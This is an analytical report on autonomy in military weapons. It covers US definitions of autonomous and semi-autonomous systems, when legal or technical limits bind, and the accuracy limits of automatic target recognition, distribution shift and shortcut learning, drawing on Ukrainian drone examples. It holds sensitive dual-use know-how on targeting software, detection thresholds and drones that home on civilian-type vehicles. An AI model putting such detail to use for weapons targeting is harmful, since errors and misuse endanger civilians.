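# Technical and Ethical Limits on Autonomy in Military AI Systems

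## Autonomy in weapons and when a limit binds

A weapon has autonomy to the extent that a machine, rather than a person, does the work of finding and attacking a target. Such weapons predate modern artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security. Since then, the number of machines has grown, and their software can recognise a wider range of things. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine.

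Most of those drones depend on a continuous radio link to a pilot, and jamming cuts that link. A strike by one small drone can also occupy three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching for enemy jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Crews of that size limit how many drones an army can fly at once. Both problems give armies a reason to automate more of the work.

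Several obstacles limit autonomy in weapons. Machines misinterpret sensor data, and no test range reproduces every situation a weapon will face. Laws and orders reserve some decisions for people, and some AI companies object to certain military uses of their models. How much each obstacle matters depends on which part of an attack the machine would take over and whether that obstacle is the one preventing it from doing so.

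### The functions in an attack

An attack involves six functions: navigating to the area, detecting that something is there, identifying what it is, selecting it as the target, approaching it, and striking it. An armed force can give any one of these to a machine and leave the others with a person. Task-level autonomy means that a machine controls one of these functions while a person still chooses the target.

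Navigation is often automated first. CSIS reports that navigation assistance is already routine in Ukraine, as is automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank or truck. ATR takes over detection and identification, but it need not be installed on a weapon. For example, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir software platform in which vision models track vehicles and structures across satellite and other sensor data. The platform alerts users when a condition they have set is met.

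A human can choose the target and leave the final approach to terminal guidance, the weapon's onboard steering. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target), could pursue a chosen target after the data link failed, though human operators flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens. Each drone could then complete the approach and strike on its own, correcting its flight path without a signal and detonating on impact.

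The US company Anduril's Altius drones are a useful example for target selection. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, according to Just Security.

### The US definitions and the loop

The United States also draws its line at that one decision. Much of the debate starts from the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. In November, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood still used the 2023 wording in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) as the model of what they call the standard view, which the International Committee of the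 Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..." from a human operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

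Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The directive gives as examples a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels, and it excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. An operator who points out the tank column on the northern road has therefore selected a target. If the operator instead tells the weapon to destroy any tank of a given type in the valley, they have not selected a target, and a weapon that can carry out that instruction is autonomous. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do almost everything else, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, ranking the selected ones, timing its shot and guiding itself to the target.

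Journalists and academics more often speak of a loop, meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to a strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the loop terms to types of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop" because a person chooses each target or group of targets. A human "on the loop" watches an operator-supervised weapon and can halt it. When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets unsupervised.

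The loop terms are a convenient but loose match for the directive's categories. A fire-and-forget missile counts as having a human in the loop, although its operator has nothing left to do after launch. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, because the directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous. Supervision also requires a working link and enough time to react, so jamming can leave the human out of the loop.

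US policy does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the Pentagon's policy, and the revised directive does not contain it either. The policy requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and this standard means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. Many states and campaigners prefer a stricter standard, meaningful human control.

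### Four test cases

Once a soldier arms a landmine, it kills without further human input, and Lundgren and Wood count landmines among the decades-old devices that fit the standard definition. One could argue that a pressure fuse does not select targets, since the directive defines target selection as the identification of a target and a fuse cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. This objection does not matter for US purposes because the directive excludes mines by name. The example shows that the definition depends on the absence of a person and has very little to do with how sophisticated the device is.

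A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, finds incoming missiles with its own radar and can fire on them without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. This makes it an autonomous weapon system, and because a sailor can stop it, an operator-supervised one. The directive exempts it from the approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attack, and only when they fire at materiel (equipment rather than people). The same gun would lose the exemption if the navy used it against people.

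A drone that tracks a vehicle its pilot chose is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the target. Classification is harder when the target changes after it is chosen. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The brigade chose a specific target group, but the tanks are no longer a group, and a drone that searches the area for them one by one is doing something close to selection. The directive does not settle whether this is allowed, because it does not specify how strictly a target group must be bounded. It is similarly unclear about missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's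 view when it switches on. If crews used careless tactics, the same missile would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon.

Software that assigns targets to other weapons is the hardest of the four to classify. It carries no explosive, so it may not count as a weapon system, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. If the software only proposes targets and a person approves each one, the arrangement looks semi-autonomous, because the directive expressly allows machines to cue targets to operators. If nobody approves them, the software selects the targets and a drone engages them, so neither system does both.

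There is a good argument that the existing text covers this arrangement anyway. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a drone that attacks whatever the software sends it is not attacking targets "selected by an operator" and does not qualify as a semi-autonomous weapon. The NATO definition of a weapon system, which Lundgren and Wood quote, also includes the equipment and services a weapon needs, which would make the drone and its software one system. But this argument is an inference from the glossary. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military actions would fall.

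### The proposal to count software as a weapon

To remove the doubt, a CSIS paper proposes that the Pentagon define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits in a munition or runs as software that commands munitions. The proposal builds on the directive's own test, which depends on the human role and not on what the system is made of. CSIS distinguishes autonomy on the platform, the individual drone that navigates and finds its target, from orchestration, the software that merges sensor feeds, tracks whose drone is where and assigns tasks. Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone, relies on a battlefield management system called Delta for orchestration. If the decision to kill moves into the orchestration software, a rule that covers only the drone will not apply to that decision, and neither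 will the testing and accountability that come with the rule.

The gap exists, at least on paper, because an army could buy drones that each qualify as semi-autonomous, buy the assigning software as an office tool, and connect the two without ever submitting an autonomous weapon for approval. It is less clear whether the proposed wording is the right way to close the gap.

Lundgren and Wood argue that the standard definition is already too broad. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that picks out foreign social-media users and "engages" them with tailored posts. CSIS would broaden it further, and its explanation of the proposal goes beyond the proposal itself, to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. The word "agent" is also open to an objection that Lundgren and Wood raise against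 a different definition, that agency implies an ability to take responsibility, which no present machine has.

Wood and colleagues supply a second objection, although they were not writing about this proposal. They treat decision support, target nomination, guidance in the last stretch of flight and full autonomy as separate kinds of system, and argue that criticisms of one do not always apply to another. With software that nominates targets, a common worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a computer recommends without thinking hard about it. That worry does not apply to a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own, because no person is involved in the decision. If all these systems shared one label and one review, the review could easily test for the wrong fault.

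The proposal also goes further than the evidence supports. CSIS expects orchestration software to select and engage targets without an operator "soon", but in the typical Ukrainian or Russian mission it describes, a commander decides whether to engage. The paper is inconsistent about the platform layer, stating first that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon could close the gap with less confusion through a narrower amendment that treats software and the weapons it commands as one weapon system whenever no person approves the targets. This is close to Just Security's more modest recommendation to clarify how the present categories apply.

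### Limits that bind

Definitions settle what a rule covers, but not whether it makes any difference. Constrained optimisation, the mathematics of maximising something under restrictions, helps with the second question. Suppose a planner picks *x* to maximise an output *f*(*x*), subject to several constraints of the form *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *b*ᵢ. At the best choice, *x*\*, constraints with room to spare, *g*ᵢ(*x*\*) < *b*ᵢ, are called slack, and those that hold with equality are called binding. Each constraint has a shadow price, the extra output the planner would gain by loosening it by one unit, which is zero for a slack constraint. In the simplest case, output equals the smallest of several capacities, so relaxing any limit except the tightest changes nothing.

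A limit on autonomy in weapons binds if removing it would change what armed forces build or use, whether the limit is physical or set by policy.

Suppose a drone unit flies 100 sorties and jamming cuts the radio link on 60 of them. Remote control can then complete at most 40 attacks. The unit already has a pilot for every sortie, so the supply of pilots is not the binding limit, and training more would not help. The unit then fits a tracker that keeps following a target once a person has chosen it. On 30 of the 60 jammed sorties, the pilot had already chosen a target when the link failed, so the tracker can complete those attacks and raise the maximum to 70. It cannot help on the other 30, because the link failed before the pilot saw anything worth attacking.

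Suppose a rule now requires a human to choose every target. If the unit has only the tracker, the rule has no effect, because no machine in the unit could choose a target anyway. Then engineers produce software that can find targets by itself and would complete 20 of the remaining 30 attacks. The rule now binds, because it prevents those 20 attacks.

| What the unit has | Attacks completed with the rule | Attacks completed without it | Cost of the rule |
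|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control only | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Remote control and tracker | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Remote control, tracker and target-finding software | 70 | 90 | 20 |

Nobody rewrote the rule between the second row and the third. Progress elsewhere made it expensive.

In the second row, repealing the rule alone would add no attacks because the software does not exist, and inventing the software alone would add none because the rule would keep it switched off. Considered separately, neither limit binds, but together they prevent 20 attacks. So the absence of the technology is not enough to show that a rule has no effect. The rule may be a reason the technology is missing, if companies see no buyer for software that the customer may not use. The table also counts only completed attacks. If some of the 20 would have hit an ambulance, the loss from the rule is smaller than it looks, and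 preventing such strikes may be the rule's purpose.

Real cases are harder to classify because nobody can see both columns of the table. The Altius drones seem to fit the third row, where a machine can do more than its users allow. But Just Security adds that such restrictions often come from remaining technical weaknesses, such as a risk of engaging the wrong target. If commanders would keep a person in charge anyway because they distrust the software, their distrust is the binding limit and the rule is still slack. Whether a rule binds can also depend on the target. Machines have been able to find radar transmitters since the Harpy, because transmitters give off a signal that a seeker can home in on. A rule requiring human choice could have bound for radar transmitters 30 years before it could for a truck under trees.

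### Four kinds of limit

Limits also differ in who can lift them. A technical limit is something the machine cannot do, so no official can waive it. Engineers have to remove it, and even then an enemy can bring it back with a new jammer.

Treaties and statutes are legally binding, and only states or legislatures can change them. Existing US statutes on autonomous weapons largely require reporting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waivers, and of changes to the directive within 30 days. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would go further by writing the directive's review process into statute, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes.

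Until Congress passes such a law, the review is internal policy, which Department of Defense staff must follow but its leaders can rewrite. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* stresses that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense, which leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, among others.

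A voluntary guideline, such as a principle or pledge, is weaker still because its author can change or drop it without breaking the law. But a limit's legal force does not determine whether it binds in practice. A treaty against a weapon that nobody can build is legally binding but has no practical effect, while an order that a minister could cancel tomorrow may be the only thing preventing a finished weapon from being deployed. Guidelines can also bind, but only where people act on them. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines, as reported in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

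## Detecting and identifying targets

Automatic target recognition (ATR) detects and identifies targets before selection, approach and strike, so an error here carries through to the later stages. For example, if the software labels a tractor as a howitzer, the weapon will steer accurately to the wrong target.

### From image to track

Automatic target recognition (ATR) starts with a sensor. A daylight camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, and a synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of its own microwave pulses. In each case, the software receives a grid of numbers, one for each pixel.

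A detector then searches the grid for objects. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic radar design to a 1993 system from Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. A fast pre-screening pass removed areas that obviously held no target, a discrimination stage separated real objects from natural clutter, and a classifier assigned the remaining objects to categories. Many newer systems do all of this in one pass. Neural networks in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family take in a whole image and output boxes around possible objects, with a score for each class.

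Suppose the network draws a box around a dark shape at the edge of a field and gives it 0.72 for "truck", 0.15 for "tank" and 0.04 for "car". The software takes the highest score and compares it with a confidence threshold that someone set in advance. If the threshold is 0.6, the operator's screen shows the shape labelled as a truck, but at 0.8 the software discards the box and the operator never sees it. A score of 0.72 means a 72 per cent chance that the object is a truck only if someone has checked a large number of boxes with that score and found trucks in about 72 per cent of them.

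Finally, a tracker links the boxes in successive video frames, so that a truck that has moved a few pixels is still treated as the same truck. Tracking can also work well when the software cannot recognize the target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module for small attack drones in which one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The pilot finds the target and flips a switch, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

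### Errors and thresholds

A false positive is an alarm with no real target behind it. A false negative is a real target that the software misses. *A high performance approach to detecting small targets* (2020), which tested detection software on infrared videos of vehicles 3.5 to 5 km away, uses the two standard measures:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

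Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the software detects. Lowering the confidence threshold lets weaker detections through, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. Raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed targets unless the confidence scores perfectly separate targets from everything else.

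Precision also depends on something outside the software, namely how common targets are. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. Among 1,000 vehicles of which 20 are military, it flags 18 of the 20, plus about 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles. About half its alarms are therefore wrong, although it errs on only one civilian vehicle in 50. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same detector produces 180 correct alarms and 16 false ones, and about 92 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *r* the recall and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that the detector flags,

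precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table adds two other thresholds for the same imaginary detector.

| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right, 20 military in 1,000 | Alarms that are right, 200 military in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 17% | 71% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 48% | 92% |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 88% | 99% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. An analyst who reviews reconnaissance video can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, so a low threshold makes sense. If a weapon strikes on the alarm alone, its designers need a high threshold, even though the weapon will then fly past six of the 20 military vehicles.

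Requiring the detector to confirm its finding in several frames does not remove the trade-off, because errors in different frames are not independent. If they were, a 2 per cent error rate would fall to 0.04 per cent after two frames. But a civilian lorry that resembles an army lorry in one frame will usually resemble it in the next.

The base rate matters more as drones fly further. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports strikes up to 160 km from the front by the Hornet, a US-made attack drone with recognition software. Nearly every vehicle moving close to the trenches belongs to an army, but many on a road 100 km back do not. Even with an equally clear view, a larger share of the software's alarms would therefore be false there, so a precision figure from the front line would not apply in the rear.

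### Pixels, heat and weather

A distant target covers very few pixels in a camera image. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 40-degree view, a seven-metre vehicle is about 64 pixels long at 300 m, 19 at 1 km and 10 at 2 km. Software often shrinks each frame before analysing it, to reduce computation. In a frame 640 pixels across, the same vehicle is about 21, 6 and 3 pixels long at those distances. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) cites a definition of small targets as those covering less than 9 by 9 pixels, and describes them in infrared images as dim and nearly shapeless. A lens with a narrower view puts more pixels on the vehicle but covers less ground, so the drone has to search for longer.

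*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available detectors score much lower on objects that appear small in the image. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, tested eight families of detector on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and requires the predicted box to match the true one closely. The best score was 59 per cent for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 8 per cent for those smaller than 32 by 32. No model reached 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air.

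These scores are not detection rates, because a model scored lower if its box left out a tank's gun barrel, even when it had found the tank. The models had also learned from civilian images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military footage is still crucial. So the 8 per cent understates what a purpose-built military system could do. The gap between large and small objects is harder to dismiss because it appeared in every model.

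For thermal cameras, engineers can turn the geometry into a probability. *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019) uses *N*, the number of cycles (pairs of light and dark bars) that the camera can resolve across the target. If *N*₅₀ is the number that gives a 50 per cent chance of recognition, the standard curve is

*P* = (*N*/*N*₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (*N*/*N*₅₀)ᴱ), where *E* = 2.7 + 0.7(*N*/*N*₅₀).

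At a fixed resolution, *N* halves when the distance doubles. A tank with a 50 per cent chance of recognition at 2 km therefore has a chance of about 94 per cent at 1 km and 11 per cent at 4 km. The real decline is steeper because the air absorbs part of the temperature contrast between the tank and its background, and the camera resolves less detail as contrast falls.

Price often limits what a cheap attack drone's camera can see well before physics does. Thermal cameras work in the dark but are expensive, according to "Jack", a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He added that detection becomes much less reliable once a target is only a few pixels in size. The Fourth Law's whole module, with camera and computer, costs around $50 to $100. The Hornet, which one analyst prices at under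 €5,000, mostly carries daytime cameras, and Russian reports of an experimental thermal version began only in early 2026. The US company Skydio sells a reconnaissance drone whose thermal camera can help an operator judge whether a vehicle was recently active, but a better camera is easier to justify on a drone that returns than on an attack drone that flies once.

Weather is harder to overcome by spending more. According to CSIS, fog, rain and snow can significantly weaken both optical and infrared sensors. Smoke also hides targets from ordinary cameras. Radar works in nearly all weather and light, but its images look so unlike photographs that methods developed for ordinary cameras often need adapting, as Zhou and colleagues explain. Crews still plan around the forecast. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew near Pokrovsk that chose a clear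 day to fly the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. The crew aborted the flight after cloud moved in and the pilot had trouble navigating. On the next deployment, in better weather, they hit a truck.

### Computing on board

Jamming can cut a drone off from any distant server, so the recognition software has to run on a computer on board. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares detectors on small Nvidia boards that can fit on a drone. On aerial images of vehicles, one full-size network scored 97.1 per cent for accuracy but processed only 1.2 frames a second, while a cut-down version scored 93.7 per cent and processed 12.4 frames a second.

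The difference in speed matters more than the three or four points of accuracy. The Hornet can dive at 200 km/h, or about 56 m a second. It would travel 46 m between processed frames with the full-size network, and less than 5 m with the smaller one. Those networks are several years old and newer boards are faster, but designers still have to choose between speed and accuracy on any board. A faster board draws more power and weighs more, which means fewer explosives, fewer sensors or a shorter range. It also costs more, and it is destroyed on impact. Most of the developers Euromaidan Press describes use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

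Ukrainian companies have responded by training small models on small datasets. They can retrain these models quickly when the enemy's equipment changes. This is a sensible approach, but Liezenga and colleagues found that bigger models outperformed smaller ones on their military footage, so a model small enough to run on a cheap chip probably loses some accuracy.

### Recognition in combat

Despite these constraints, the distance at which Ukrainian drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in optimal conditions, according to a CSIS study. One product in the study, the ZIR kit, detects and locks on to targets from 1 km away.

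If the software recognises a target at 1 km instead of 300 m, the pilot of a drone flying at 110 km/h has about 33 seconds to check what it has found, instead of about 10. The drone can also recognise the target while the pilot still receives video, because the portable jammers that Russian forces place around valuable equipment reach roughly 200 to 300 m.

But not every drone has reached an acquisition distance of 1 km. Shumlianskyi puts the Hornet's average at 300 to 500 m as of May 2026, based on Russian examinations of wreckage and on media reports. This does not necessarily conflict with the 1 km figure, since the distance depends on the lens, the drone's height and the size of the target. The difference shows that an average across products is a poor guide to any one of them.

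Recognition range also doesn't measure how often the software is right. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously to Euromaidan Press in 2026, said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. He said the military had plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but a model trained on it "still misses quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see". He was describing low recall, which he expected to improve with time.

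Others report the opposite experience. *Found It, Hit It*, a Ukrainian-language report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, quotes a speaker who says that AI can see a target a kilometre away and put a box around it when the person watching may not see it at all. Both accounts could be true. Software does not get tired and examines every part of every frame, while a person is better at inferring a tank from a track that ends at a suspicious bush. Neither account includes a count of targets found and missed, so they don't show which experience is more common. The officer had no product to sell, and his testimony does count against any general claim that the machine now sees better than the pilot.

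### What accuracy claims measure

Developers offer more precise numbers, but these often do not measure performance in combat. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with "over 80% certainty". He demonstrated it on a computer with pictures of combat vehicles, each labelled with a percentage, which was as high as 90 per cent for vehicles in the foreground and lower for those further back. If these percentages are the model's own confidence scores, as the display suggests, they do not measure how often it is correct. A vehicle that the model missed would have had no percentage. Hipp expects the next version to match the best pilots, which implies that the present one does not.

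Academic results are easier to check but can still mislead. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) report in *YOLOatr* a score of 99.6 per cent for distinguishing four vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, in thermal images from a US Army collection. They trained and tested the model at the same distances, 1 to 2.5 km. The collection has a single one-minute video of each vehicle for each distance and time of day, so the test frames came from the same clips as the training frames. When they tested the model at 3 km, a distance not used in training, the score fell to 37.7 per cent. At that distance, the model found 62 per cent of the tanks, and only 28 per cent of the objects it labelled as pickups were pickups.

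The extra half-kilometre cannot explain most of that drop, because Safdar and colleagues' model scored 99.5 per cent at night when they trained and tested it at 5 km. The 3 km result therefore reflects unfamiliar images more than optics. They did not analyse false alarms, which a commander would need to know about before letting the software trigger a strike.

A figure for false alarms can be ambiguous. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent, according to CSIS. CSIS does not specify whether this means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that the software mistakes 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds for threats. The second could produce a large number of false alarms, since the microphones pick up far more cars and birds than cruise missiles. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield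 AI Do?* advertises the detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, but this figure does not measure how often the detection is correct.

Helsing has been more cautious. It did not answer DW's question about the HX-2's hit rate, but said the drone had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment of its wartime performance. To assess any of these systems convincingly, evaluators would need to take a large sample of ordinary missions, have people label every vehicle in the footage, and report precision and recall separately for each distance, target type and weather condition.

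### An object and its status

Even if engineers solved these problems and a detector always named the object correctly, it would identify it only by its appearance, which is often not enough to decide whether to attack it. The HX-2 can identify targets by itself, but its pilot told DW that it cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed. The classifier still labels a burnt-out tank as a tank, and attacking it wastes a drone.

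The same gap matters more when civilians are involved. The ZIR kit's target types include civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as tanks and artillery. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which summarises a Reuters report, describes a model trained to recognise cars, trucks and motorcycles. The military reason is that armies move much of their food, ammunition and men in ordinary vehicles. Civilians drive the *buhanka*, a Soviet-designed van that Russian troops also use for supplies. The Hornet can be programmed to recognise this van and home in on it without help from an operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* (2026).

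Accounts differ on whether the operator or the software chooses the Hornet's targets. Shumlianskyi writes that on-screen prompts show the operator what types of target the software has detected, and the operator chooses which to engage. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can select its own target even without a connection to the pilot. The drone may have more than one mode, which would make both accounts correct.

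The difference matters because an operator can use information that is not in the image. They may know that the army closed this road to civilians last week, or that the van left an ammunition depot ten minutes ago. Such knowledge changes the earlier formula's *p*, the share of vehicles on that road that are military, and can make a mediocre detector's alarms trustworthy. Software could use some of the same information if someone supplied it, but a better camera or a larger network would not provide it. Thermal imaging can show that a truck's engine is warm, but not whether the people under the canvas are soldiers heading to the front or families leaving it, whom the law treats very differently.

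## Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

A recognition model's accuracy applies to images like those its developers used to train and test it. Safdar and colleagues' thermal-image model, for example, did far worse at a distance not included in its training data. In a war, snowfall, new vehicles or an enemy repainting its trucks can also make images differ from the training data. Any such difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

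### Kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*). This can be factored as *p*(*y*|*x*)*p*(*x*) or *p*(*x*|*y*)*p*(*y*). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, classify shifts in this distribution by which of these factors changes.

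In a covariate shift, the input distribution *p*(*x*) changes but the correct label for any given image, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. For example, a model trained on summer photographs of tanks might be given images of tanks in snow, which have different pixels but should get the same label. The shift can cause errors because the model has learned the correct rule only for images like its training examples, not for every possible image.

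In a label shift, the label frequencies *p*(*y*) change but each class looks the same as before. The smaller share of military vehicles on roads far behind the front is one example. If someone knows the new frequencies, simple arithmetic can correct for this:

*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*y*|*x*) × *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*y*) / *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*y*).

Suppose half the vehicles in the training data were military, and a well-calibrated model gives a truck an 80 per cent probability of being military. On a road where only 5 per cent of vehicles are military, the odds fall from 4:1 to about 0.21:1, and the probability falls to 17 per cent.

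Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as a label shift, but the correction cannot help because the new class had a frequency of zero in the training data. If an army starts using small tracked robots to carry supplies, a classifier that knows only tanks, trucks and cars must label them as one of those or report nothing.

The correct label for the same image can change too. This is called concept shift. For example, if a brigade captures enemy trucks and drives them, the correct label for a picture of those trucks changes from "enemy" to "friendly".

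Several conditions often change at once, as they did in a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021 and Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recognition program performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

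Simpson gave round numbers and no sample size, and the test cannot show whether the sensor, the angle or the number of missiles caused the errors. Even so, the gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy is the most worrying part, as Simpson said. A confidence threshold is supposed to stop doubtful identifications, but it does not stop wrong ones that the program rates with high confidence.

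The obvious remedy is more varied training data. A car company can get it by sending out more cars to film pedestrians, but it is much harder to photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every angle, so weapons developers increasingly add artificial images.

### Shortcut learning

More data helps only if the model learns the right thing from it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning share one underlying cause: the network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

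This happens because training reinforces any cue that reduces errors. Suppose every tank in a dataset stands on gravel and every truck on grass. A network that has learned only to associate gravel with tanks makes no errors in training or on test images from the same sites, so an ordinary test cannot reveal the problem. The network would classify every truck on a gravel road as a tank.

Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in animal psychology and education, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. For example, a student might memorise past exam papers instead of learning the subject. To detect a shortcut in a model that recognises vehicles, researchers can hide the vehicle in an image and check whether the model still identifies it correctly.

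### Recognising vehicles that are not there

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images from two public collections. MSTAR, the standard benchmark for more than 25 years, contains ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. The newer collection contains 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced it as a replacement for the outdated MSTAR.

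Each image in the experiment was 128 pixels square and contained one vehicle. Shaya trained separate copies of a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, on three versions of the images:

- the whole image
- the background only, with a square over the vehicle set to zero
- the vehicle only, with everything outside a square around it set to zero

The square was the same size for every vehicle within each test, so its size could not reveal whether it hid a car or a bus. Shaya ran each experiment three times from different random starting points and reported the averages.

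| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time from a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2004, but the newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has it too. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so the position of the blanked square might have revealed which vehicle it was. A further control ruled this out, as a network given only that position scored 5.2 per cent.

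These background scores show that the ground contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but a network given the whole image might not use that information, since the vehicle alone is also enough. The test on new scenes is better evidence that it does. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors.

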